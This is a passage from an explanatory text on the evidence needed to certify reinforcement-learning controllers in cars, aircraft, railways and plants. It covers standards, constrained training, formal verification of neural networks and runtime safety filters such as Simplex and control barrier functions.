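This is strong evidence that self-play can produce competent driving, but we can't reliably infer from it how often the policy would crash on real roads. The simulator gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles, so it didn't have to detect them in camera images. A real car's perception system might miss a pedestrian at dusk, and people may behave in ways that copies of a policy never do.

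*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu et al., 2022), a study by researchers at Waymo and its sister companies, combined RL with imitation of human drivers, using data from more than 100,000 miles of city driving. In the most difficult simulated scenarios, the combination reduced failures by over 38% compared with imitation alone. Imitation did well in ordinary traffic, where the recordings contained plenty of examples, but there were few examples of near-collisions to learn from.

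The paper tests a research policy in simulation, so the result doesn't show that RL explains the road record of Waymo's robotaxis. A robotaxi also depends on its sensors, maps, other software and remote staff. Unless a company discloses which decisions a learned policy makes and which version was running, even an excellent crash record provides little evidence about RL.

The policy's role is much better documented in one road experiment. In November 2022, the CIRCLES project put about 100 specially equipped cars, with people behind the wheel, into the morning traffic on a motorway near Nashville to see whether they could smooth out stop-and-go waves. Jang and colleagues describe the learned controllers in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening*. On most of the cars, the policy adjusted the target speed and following gap of the factory-fitted cruise control, which still handled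 the distance to the car ahead.

This arrangement resembles the reactor with a separate trip. A bad policy could slow traffic or leave an awkward gap, but it couldn't simply command the car to drive into the vehicle in front. The experiment supports using RL on top of an existing controller to improve traffic flow, but it doesn't test a policy that makes emergency braking decisions itself.

### Why DO-178C fits a trained network poorly

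DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Level A applies if a software failure could cause a catastrophe, and level E if it would have no effect on safety. For large airliners, regulators expect catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, usually below one in a billion flight hours. DO-178C sets objectives for how developers write, review and test software, with 71 at level A, but it doesn't measure the software's failure rate.

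Developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The links from code to requirements reveal functions that no requirement covers. As with the reactor policy, a trained network may have no part that corresponds to a single requirement. A reviewer can then only link the whole network to all the requirements, which does not help find unwanted functions.

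Level A also requires a demanding form of test coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For a conventional rule that sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and descending, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition true, and one with only the descent condition true.

In a common type of neural network, each neuron passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero. A few tests might switch each of 1,000 neurons on and off at least once, which would satisfy the coverage rule. But they would examine only a few of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns that are possible in principle, each with its own formula for the output.

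DO-178C still works for the conventional program that runs the network. It can also suit some learned or optimised controllers if engineers can express them in a simpler form. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, for instance, designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and calculated the best advice for each situation in advance. They used dynamic programming, which solves the problem from known probabilities, rather than RL. The result is a fixed table of numbers that engineers can inspect and test. A standard for the airliner version, RTCA DO-385, appeared in 2018. A table becomes impractical when a controller has many inputs, which is one reason to use a neural network.

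### Aviation guidance stops short of RL

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a separate process for machine learning. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) classifies AI by the human's role. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI works with people as a team and may carry out some decisions under human oversight. Level 3 covers more autonomous systems.

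For levels 1 and 2, developers define the conditions of use, show that their data cover those conditions, train the model, and test it both before and after installing it on the aircraft's computer. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning with models that do not change in use. EASA left RL and level 3 for later work and excluded online learning. An RL-trained autopilot that flies without human oversight therefore falls outside the guidance because of both its training method and its autonomy.

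Extending the data requirements to RL won't be straightforward. In supervised learning, an assessor can check whether a fixed set of labelled images contains enough examples of runways in fog. An RL policy partly creates its own training data, because its actions affect which situations it meets next. As the policy improves at avoiding stalls, it may meet so few of them that it loses the ability to recover. The assessor would have to examine the simulator, the starting conditions and how they changed during training, as well as the finished policy.

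EASA began turning its guidance into formal rules in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness. Comments were due in February 2026. The proposal again concerns levels 1 and 2, so it offers no quick route to approval for an autonomous RL controller.

The US Federal Aviation Administration takes a similar position on systems that keep learning in use. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" (frozen) AI from "learning" (online) AI and addresses frozen systems first. Online learning would need a form of continuous assurance that doesn't yet exist.

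SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing a joint process for certifying products with machine learning (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). The document was still a draft in 2025, and its first edition concentrates on supervised learning with frozen models. Until a standard or guidance covers RL, an applicant has to agree on a special approach with the regulator. The applicant could also put the policy beneath a trusted backup, as the standard ASTM F3269 describes.

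### What RL has done in flight

The US military has tested learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. The programme began with simulated dogfights. In August 2020, an RL agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, partly by making head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The agent also received exact information about its opponent's position. In a real aircraft, nobody could have expected the policy to follow rules that its reward didn't include.

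Between December 2022 and September 2023, the research agency DARPA and its partners flew machine-learning agents on the X-62A in 21 test flights. These included the first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could take over, but DARPA says they didn't need to during the dogfights.

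The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. These rapid changes helped the researchers correct problems, but the last flights tested a different system from the first. The results show that learned agents can fly a demanding manoeuvre in a real aircraft under expert supervision, but the results don't provide a failure rate for any one version of the software. DARPA's announcement refers to machine learning in general, so it isn't clear how much of the flying each RL policy did.

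Researchers from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center tested a controller that learned while it flew a Cessna Citation business jet with a crew on board. Konatala and colleagues (2024) describe the experiments in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*. The experiments show that a carefully designed learner can work on a real aircraft for the length of a test. Certification would also require evidence about what the controller might learn after a sensor fault or in unusual weather.

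*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports 25 races between Swift, an RL-controlled drone, and three human champions. Swift won 15 races and set the fastest time. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent and four followed a collision with a gate, so it crashed in about a third of its races. That crash rate is good for a racing drone but would be unacceptable for an aircraft carrying passengers.

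The clearest case of regular use involved a slower vehicle with nobody on board. *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes a policy trained for Loon, a company that provided internet access from high-altitude balloons. The policy chose whether a balloon should rise, descend or stay at the same height, so that the wind would keep it near a target. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, balloons with the RL controller stayed within 50 kilometres of the target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous controller. Loon then used the policy in its fleet.

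The score measured coverage and did not account for the risk that a balloon could burst, run out of power or drift down into airliners' airspace. Google researchers later released a simulator of the balloons in which separate safety layers override the policy to prevent these events.

### Railways: the policy may drive, but something else stops the train

Railways have long separated driving from protection. EN 50126 describes the safety lifecycle of a railway system, from definition and hazard analysis to removal. EN 50129 sets requirements for accepting electronic signalling systems, including a safety case. The National Academies list its international counterpart, IEC 62425, as the railway extension of IEC 61508.

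Engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous event such as giving a train permission to enter an occupied section of track. They then divide this rate among the functions that prevent the event. The functions with the strictest targets must meet safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4).

EU law gives a company three ways to show that the risk of a significant change is acceptable. The company can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that is already accepted, or estimate the risk explicitly. A learned safety function has no established code and usually no accepted equivalent, so the company usually has to estimate the risk explicitly. If a failure of the function could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the law's design target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours.

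No general railway rule forbids RL. The obstacle is demonstrating that an RL controller is safe. The 2011 software standard EN 50128 marked one use of AI, correcting faults during operation, as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and developers who used it anyway had to justify the choice. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023, but there is still no accepted process for showing that a deep RL policy meets SIL 4.

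A learned policy is more realistic in automatic train operation, which controls acceleration and braking between stations. The policy could save energy by having the train coast earlier or run more smoothly. A separate automatic train protection system calculates the latest safe braking point and applies the emergency brake if the train passes it.

For example, a train travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,140 metres to stop. If the driving policy brakes one second late, the train travels another 40 metres. The protection system has to allow for its own delay, wet rails and errors in the measured speed, but it doesn't have to rely on the policy. Like the reactor policy, the driving policy still affects risk through how often it triggers the protection system.

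Driverless trains on open lines are harder, because the protection system usually accounts for other trains and speed limits but does not detect a person or a fallen tree on the track, which a human driver normally watches for. The German project safe.trAIn worked on safety evidence for AI that detects such obstacles, a task for perception and supervised learning. If an RL policy also decided how to respond to an obstacle, the protection system might not catch its mistakes, so the policy would need the evidence required of a safety function.

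RL has had more attention in scheduling, where it decides which train goes first after a delay. In the 2020 Flatland competition, held on a simulated rail network, a team that relied on conventional planning methods beat the best RL entry. A scheduling policy can cause long delays, but on a real railway the interlocking, a separate system that prevents conflicting routes, would still stop it from sending two trains onto the same section of track.

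## Can training or mathematical proof make the policy safe?

An interlocking can stop a bad scheduling policy from causing a train collision, but a policy that performs a safety function itself has no such backup. Developers can train the policy under a limit on harm, or they can try to prove that the finished policy avoids a particular danger. Constrained training usually reduces harm a great deal but does not eliminate it. A proof can completely rule out a danger, but only in a mathematical model of the system.

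### Training with a price on harm

The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the safety limit into a price. Let J(π) be the policy's expected return, J_C(π) its expected cost and d the limit on that cost. Training works with the combined objective

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Each round of training has three steps:

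1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α sets the size of the step.
3. Adjust the policy a little towards a higher reward minus λ times the cost.

Suppose the reactor may spend at most 5 minutes per batch above 180 °C. Each hot minute saves cooling water worth one point of reward, so hot minutes are worthwhile only while the penalty λ for each one is below 1. Let α be 0.1, and suppose each round changes the number of hot minutes by 4(1 − λ), with a minimum of zero.

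| Round | Price λ | Hot minutes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The policy exceeds the limit in eight of these 16 rounds. The early violations occur because the penalty for hot minutes starts at zero. The later ones occur because the penalty depends on the sum of past violations and so reacts late. It keeps rising until the policy is safe, then falls for so long that hot minutes again bring more reward than the penalty takes away.

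Control engineers call this integral control, and they have standard ways to stabilize it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) made the penalty respond to the current violation and its rate of change, in addition to the accumulated violation. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also estimate the disturbances that affect the violation. They start with a loose limit and tighten it gradually, deliberately allowing some early violations.

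There are proofs that such training eventually converges. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes one for a variant in which the penalty weight depends on the state. If the estimates of reward and cost learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the penalty weight slowest, training converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof gives no limit on violations during training.

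Such violations matter on real equipment, and also in a simulator if the team stops training when the policy is over the limit. In the example, a policy released after round 12 would spend twice the permitted time above 180 °C.

### What the benchmarks show

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, created simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. They compared PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Ordinary PPO exceeded the limit on such behaviour in all 26 single-robot tasks they list, reaching up to 38 times the limit. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in seven, reaching at most 2.6 times the limit.

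Some of that improvement came from robots barely moving, and so seldom hitting anything. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, but in six of those 14 it earned less than a tenth of ordinary PPO's reward.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often training episodes exceeded a cost limit of 25. With PPO-Lagrangian, between 47% and 90% of episodes did so in four tasks with a simulated car or racing car. Their own method reduced this to between 21% and 50%. In three of the four tasks with a legged robot, the share was below 1% even with PPO-Lagrangian, so the difficulty depends heavily on the task.

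Their results for finished policies are more relevant to safety after release. In a swimming task, four policies had average costs between 16.8 and 22.4, all within the limit of 25, but each exceeded the limit in 12% to 38% of episodes. The researchers were testing their own method, so they had a reason to make its rivals look bad, but the two policies trained with their method still exceeded the limit in 12% and 14% of episodes. In a plant that runs 500 batches a year, a rate of 12% would mean 60 batches over the limit.

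This is possible because the constraint applies only to the average. A limit on each state would be stricter. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a neural network that sets a separate penalty weight for each state. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it led to fewer violations during training than earlier methods. But the network learns these weights from experience, so a weight may be wrong in a state that training rarely reached.

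Another approach corrects the policy's actions while it learns. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter that replaced unsafe actions, and rewarded the policy for proposing safe ones. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Their theorem assumes a simplified model and a controller that already satisfies the safety condition. Nobody has proved that the trained network satisfies that condition on its own, so the evidence that the unfiltered robot is safe comes from experiments.

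### Proving what a network will output

Formal verification can cover every input in a specified range, including inputs never tested. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Because its original rule table was so large, researchers proposed replacing it with 45 neural networks that together were 1,000 times smaller. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. The networks learn to imitate the table and are not trained by RL, but the same verification methods apply to an RL policy because they examine the finished network.

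The networks choose among five advisories: no turn, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Researchers check, for example, that the system commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This is an input-output property because it concerns a single decision by the network.

A tiny network for the reactor valve shows how such a proof works. Let x be the number of degrees above 180 °C, from 0 to 10, and let the valve opening in per cent be

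40 + 10·max(0, x) − 10·max(0, x − 4)

The valve must stay at least 20% open. To check this, a verifier first calculates a range for each term. The first maximum lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 6, so the opening is at least 40 + 0 − 60 = −20. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines the smallest value of the first term with the largest value of the second, although they occur at different temperatures.

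The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 4. Below 4, the second maximum is zero and the opening is at least 40%. Above 4, the first maximum is at least 4, so the opening is at least 40 + 40 − 60 = 20%. Together the two cases prove the property for every temperature in the range, including those between test points. Large networks need far more splits, and the verifier can run out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the problems researchers now attempt in the annual competition. The last column gives the total time allowed divided by the number of questions.

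| Problem | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Questions | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Stability of neural controllers | 275 | 6 | 80 | 27 seconds |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 90 seconds |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The largest network has over 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. However, these sizes describe the problems set, which the tools may not all solve, and a tool scores nothing on a question it can't answer within the time limit. Questions about image networks also tend to be narrower, such as whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its label. The two problems about control over time use much smaller networks.

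Neural-network verification is growing quickly. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and it introduced a format for properties that involve several networks at once. Engineers could use this format to check whether a retrained reactor policy ever opens the valve less than the previous version.

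### Proving what the aircraft will do

Even if every decision satisfies its property, a sequence of decisions may end in a collision. Reachability analysis therefore combines the network with equations for the aircraft's motion and calculates which states the whole system can reach.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from unsafe states, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided these states into 1,267,200 regions by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory needed to reach that region. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the path led back to a normal start,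 with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart.

To make the calculation manageable, the researchers rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network. Whenever the rounded system failed, they replayed the case with the original networks. They usually found a real failure within a minute, even though they had assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed.

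In one case, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch came as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

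Verifying the usual properties of ACAS Xu was not enough to show that it was safe. Researchers had concentrated on single decisions, such as turning away from an aircraft directly ahead, and those checks don't cover an aircraft catching up from behind. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that any system in service has the same fault.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower case, in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof covers the version with rounded inputs, so designers relying on it would have to install the rounding too. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

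The method was also much faster than an earlier one. Earlier researchers had needed 227 processor-hours to check a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds, although on a machine with many processors.

### Calculating the probability of harm

Reachability analysis checks whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state. If sensors and pumps fail at random, the system often can, and engineers need to know how likely that is. Probabilistic model checking calculates this probability from an abstraction, a simplified model that groups the system's states into a limited number of cells.

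Suppose the reactor has three cells: normal, hot (180 to 195 °C) and unsafe. Each minute, a normal reactor becomes hot with probability 0.01. A hot reactor returns to normal with probability 0.9, becomes unsafe with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays hot. Let u_k be the probability of becoming unsafe within k minutes. Then

u_k(normal) = 0.99·u_{k−1}(normal) + 0.01·u_{k−1}(hot)

u_k(hot) = 0.9·u_{k−1}(normal) + 0.099·u_{k−1}(hot) + 0.001

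Both are zero at k = 0. After 600 steps, a batch that starts in the normal cell has a probability of about 0.0066, or one in 150, of becoming unsafe. The specified limit was one in 100,000, so this reactor would need a much better policy or additional protection.

The hot cell includes both 181 °C and 194 °C, although the reactor is closer to danger at 194 °C. To ensure they don't underestimate the risk, the engineers should use the worst probability anywhere in the cell. If that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the result rises to about 6%. Smaller cells would give a tighter bound, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, three variables need a million cells and six need a trillion.

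Engineers also have to know the transition probabilities, and for a real plant they often don't. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate them from recorded transitions. Their method searches for a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The parameter η gives the confidence that the result calculated from the data is correct.

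The guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear combination of known features and that each step of the backward calculation uses independent data. If engineers reuse the same data to search for a safe set and keep updating it during operation, they need a further argument to claim the guarantee. This would be normal for a controller that keeps learning, so the method doesn't yet solve the problem of certifying one.

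### Where a proof stops

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A verifier can show that a reactor's cooling valve stays at least 20% open, but the reactor can still overheat if the reaction needs the valve 40% open.

The model of the plant is also a simplification. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. A collision could in principle occur between checks. They write that the analysis could be extended to continuous time.

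Sensors are harder to model. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, so a verifier can represent a sensor error as a small interval around each number. Errors in camera images can't be described so simply. A proof that a driving policy brakes for any pedestrian in its list of objects also doesn't help if the vision system fails to list one.

The computer's arithmetic can differ from the mathematics in the proof. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer rounds the 1 away. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so a network that barely satisfies a property in the proof may violate it on the aircraft's computer.

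In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network. Developers can reduce the problem by proving the property with a margin larger than any rounding error.

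The verifier itself may also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Over two months, two researchers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026. Despite its ranking, an assessor would want a separate check of its proofs before relying on them for a safety function.

### Should the highest integrity levels require proof?

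Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical applications. The best argument for this view is that simulation can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters between two aircraft in batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, batches averaged 17 collisions. When their relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. A developer who ran one such batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe in these conditions, but the backward search found a collision.

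The opposing view is that such a proof certifies the wrong thing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. It proposes concentrating proof on parts and interfaces whose correct behaviour people can specify. The paper mainly discusses models much larger than a reactor policy, but the ACAS Xu case supports the same point for small networks.

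The SIL table helps to weigh the two views. Suppose a proof shows that a policy never fails while its assumptions hold, but they break down in one operating hour in 10,000, perhaps because of a sensor fault. If the policy then fails dangerously one time in 100, the rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour

This is 100 times the upper limit for SIL 4, even though the proof is flawless. Requiring a proof at the highest levels is reasonable, but the developer should also have to measure how often the proof's assumptions fail and show what happens when they do.

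Such a rule would favour simple policies. The reactor policy's developers could plausibly prove the properties they need. A policy that steers a car from camera images couldn't meet the rule with current methods, so its developers would have to assign the safety function to something simpler.

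## Can an independent safeguard keep an unproven policy safe?

That simpler component can be a safeguard that checks the policy's actions during operation and overrides the dangerous ones, an arrangement engineers call runtime assurance. Nobody has to prove anything about the neural network, because the safety claim depends on the safeguard, the fallback controller that takes over, and the assumptions about the plant built into both.

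### One decision, worked through

Consider the car on the dry road again, with an obstacle 25 metres ahead. It moves at 15 metres per second, brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared and reacts after 0.15 seconds, so it needs 21 metres to stop. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next half-second. Before the command reaches the motor, a filter calculates what would follow:

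1. The car would travel 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.75 metres, which leaves a gap of 17.25 metres.
2. Its speed would rise to 16 metres per second.
3. From that speed it would need 16 × 0.15 + 16²/(2 × 6) = 23.7 metres to stop.

The filter rejects the command because the gap would be too short. Holding the speed would also fail the check, because it would leave 17.5 metres where the car needs 21. The gentlest braking that passes is about 2.5 metres per second squared.

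Suppose rain has cut the available braking to 3 metres per second squared, but the filter's model still uses 6. The filter again blocks acceleration and applies the brakes fully, but the car needs 39.75 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 9.4 metres per second (34 km/h). If the model had used 3, the filter would have braked when the obstacle was still 40 metres away.

The designers could set the number to 3 permanently. The car would then be safe in this rain, but on dry roads it would brake almost 19 metres earlier than necessary.

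### Simplex: switching to a fallback controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in 2001. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted one:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A decision module predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The module checks whether this state is in the recoverable region, from which the fallback controller can bring the system back without breaking a limit on the way.
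4. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
5. The policy regains control once the system is well inside the region.

The check can be a single formula. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use the margin

Δ(s) = 1 − sᵀPs

where s is the deviation from the desired state and P is a matrix that engineers calculate in advance. The policy stays in control while Δ is above a threshold. If the fallback can correct any temperature error up to 5 degrees, for example, the margin is 1 − (error/5)². With a threshold of 0.5, the fallback takes over at an error of about 3.5 degrees.

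The engineers need a model of the plant under the fallback controller, but they don't need to know how the policy works. They can replace the policy without recalculating the recoverable region.

### Discrete shields: blocking actions in advance

A shield is built from a plant model with a finite number of states and actions. For every state, a program calculates which actions leave a way to avoid all bad states afterwards. During operation, the shield looks up the current state, lets a permitted action through and replaces a forbidden one with a permitted one.

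If the requirement is to avoid the bad states with certainty, such a shield is safe and as permissive as possible, because it never blocks a policy that already meets the requirement. But it needs the whole Markov decision process, or at least the part that matters for safety. For a real plant, engineers have to build that model from cells, and the number of cells grows as quickly as it does in probabilistic model checking.

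### Barrier filters: changing an action as little as possible

A control barrier function h(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The barrier certificates for unreliable networks proved something about a fixed controller, whereas a barrier filter corrects whatever command arrives. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x)

so h may fall quickly far from the boundary but must stop falling when it reaches zero. For a plant with the equation dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the filter solves this quadratic program at every step:

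minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −k·h(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

L_f h is the rate at which h changes without any command, and L_g h is the effect of the command on that rate. The result is the permitted command closest to the policy's own.

Suppose the tank must stay below 90 °C and full power heats it by 3 degrees a minute. Let h = 90 − T, let u be the heater power from 0 to 1, and let k be 0.5 per minute. The inequality becomes 3u ≤ 0.5(90 − T). At 84 °C it permits full power. At 88 °C it permits a third of full power, so the filter reduces a full-power command to that level. At 90 °C the heater must be off. This model leaves out the heat stored in the coil, so the real tank would overshoot.

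Sometimes the program has no solution. Suppose the car's designers require a gap of at least one second's travel, so h is the gap minus the speed times one second. At 25 metres and 15 metres per second, with k = 0.5 per second, the inequality demands braking at 10 metres per second squared. The brakes can't do that, although the car could still stop in time. A barrier built from the stopping distance,

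h = gap − 0.15v − v²/12

demands only 4.9 in the same situation. It never demands more than 6 while h is zero or above, because its formula already contains the limit of the brakes.

In June 2026, Cao and colleagues reported on a safety filter that used the distances to the limits as barriers. Its barrier program often had no solution, especially near the boundary. On a simulated four-legged robot, training with the filter led to 17,502 violations on average, compared with 1,896 without any filter. They say that more tuning might help, and the filter was an alternative they were comparing with their own method. The result is a reason to be cautious about hastily built barriers, but it doesn't show how well a carefully designed one would work.

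A safeguard can also be too slow. In the same study, choosing an action with the barrier filter took 8.9 milliseconds on average for the four-legged robot, whose control loop runs every 5 milliseconds. A simulation can pause while the filter runs, but the delay would make a real robot miss its control deadlines.

### Predictive filters: rehearsing the escape

A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by an escape manoeuvre, as in the car example. It accepts the action only if the simulated system breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Otherwise it carries out the escape manoeuvre it checked at the previous step. Some versions search for the best escape at each step instead of using a fixed one.

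The simulation has to be accurate from the proposed action to the end of the escape. If it stops too early, the filter may accept an action that leads to an unavoidable collision just after that point.

| Design | Response to a dangerous proposal | What the designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback controller takes over. | How the plant behaves under the fallback, and from which states it recovers |
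| Discrete shield | A permitted action replaces the proposal. | The relevant states and actions, and the probabilities of moving between states |
| Barrier filter | The nearest permitted command replaces the proposal. | The plant's equations, and a barrier that respects the limits of the actuators |
| Predictive filter | The system follows an escape plan. | A model that is accurate until the escape ends, and a safe state for it to end in |

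### ASTM F3269: runtime assurance for aircraft

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard based on the Simplex idea. ASTM first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems in general. It divides the system into a complex function, which could be an RL policy, and the trusted parts around it. An input manager supplies checked data, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with its limits, and a switch transfers control to one or more recovery functions.

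Developers must build the trusted parts to the level of assurance the hazard requires. If these parts are conventional software, DO-178C suits them well. The complex function can meet a lower standard, but only if the monitor detects every dangerous departure early enough for the recovery to work.

The standard doesn't set the limits or prove that a recovery manoeuvre works, and an aviation authority still has to accept the result. But a similar safeguard is already in use with human pilots. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control.

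### What should trigger the fallback?

A dangerous proposal is only one reason to take control away from a policy. For the car, the list could include:

- the next action would leave too little room to stop;
- no valid sensor message has arrived for 0.3 seconds;
- two distance sensors disagree by more than a metre;
- the car has left its operating domain, for instance because the road is icy;
- the filter has failed to finish its calculation in time.

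Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful result as a fact. A camera system that can't determine whether a shape is a pedestrian would then trigger the fallback too.

The designers also need a rule for handing control back to the policy. If the car returns to the policy as soon as it is barely safe, the policy may drive it straight back to the limit, and control will keep switching between the policy and the safeguard. This "chattering" can wear out brakes and valves. To prevent it, the designers can set a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away.

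### Does a filter make the policy perform worse?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce performance. The proof is for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Any policy behaves safely behind this filter, and a policy that is already safe passes through unchanged, so the best filtered policy earns the same long-run reward as the best safe policy.

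The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time, rewards are bounded and training starts in a safe state. In practice, training reaches the best result only if the learning algorithm also converges. That result is the best only among safe policies, so an unsafe one may still earn more reward.

A perfect filter is rarely available. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for calculating the largest safe set become impractical above about six continuous state variables. Their test tasks provided more than 40 measurements, so they trained approximate filters for a simulated car on two tasks. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. With a predictive filter, the car committed no violations in five training runs per task and performed at least as well as it did without a filter.

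The predictive filter could give this guarantee because stopping was known to be safe for the simulated car, so the result would not carry over to an aircraft.

Cao and colleagues found a less favourable result for abrupt switching. On a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a policy trained with a Simplex switch earned 17.5 points, compared with 741 for their own method, which blends the two controllers:

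action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × fallback's action

Here λ rises smoothly to 1 as the system approaches the boundary. After an abrupt switch to the fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next override. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the eventual result with a perfect filter and doesn't limit how long training may take.

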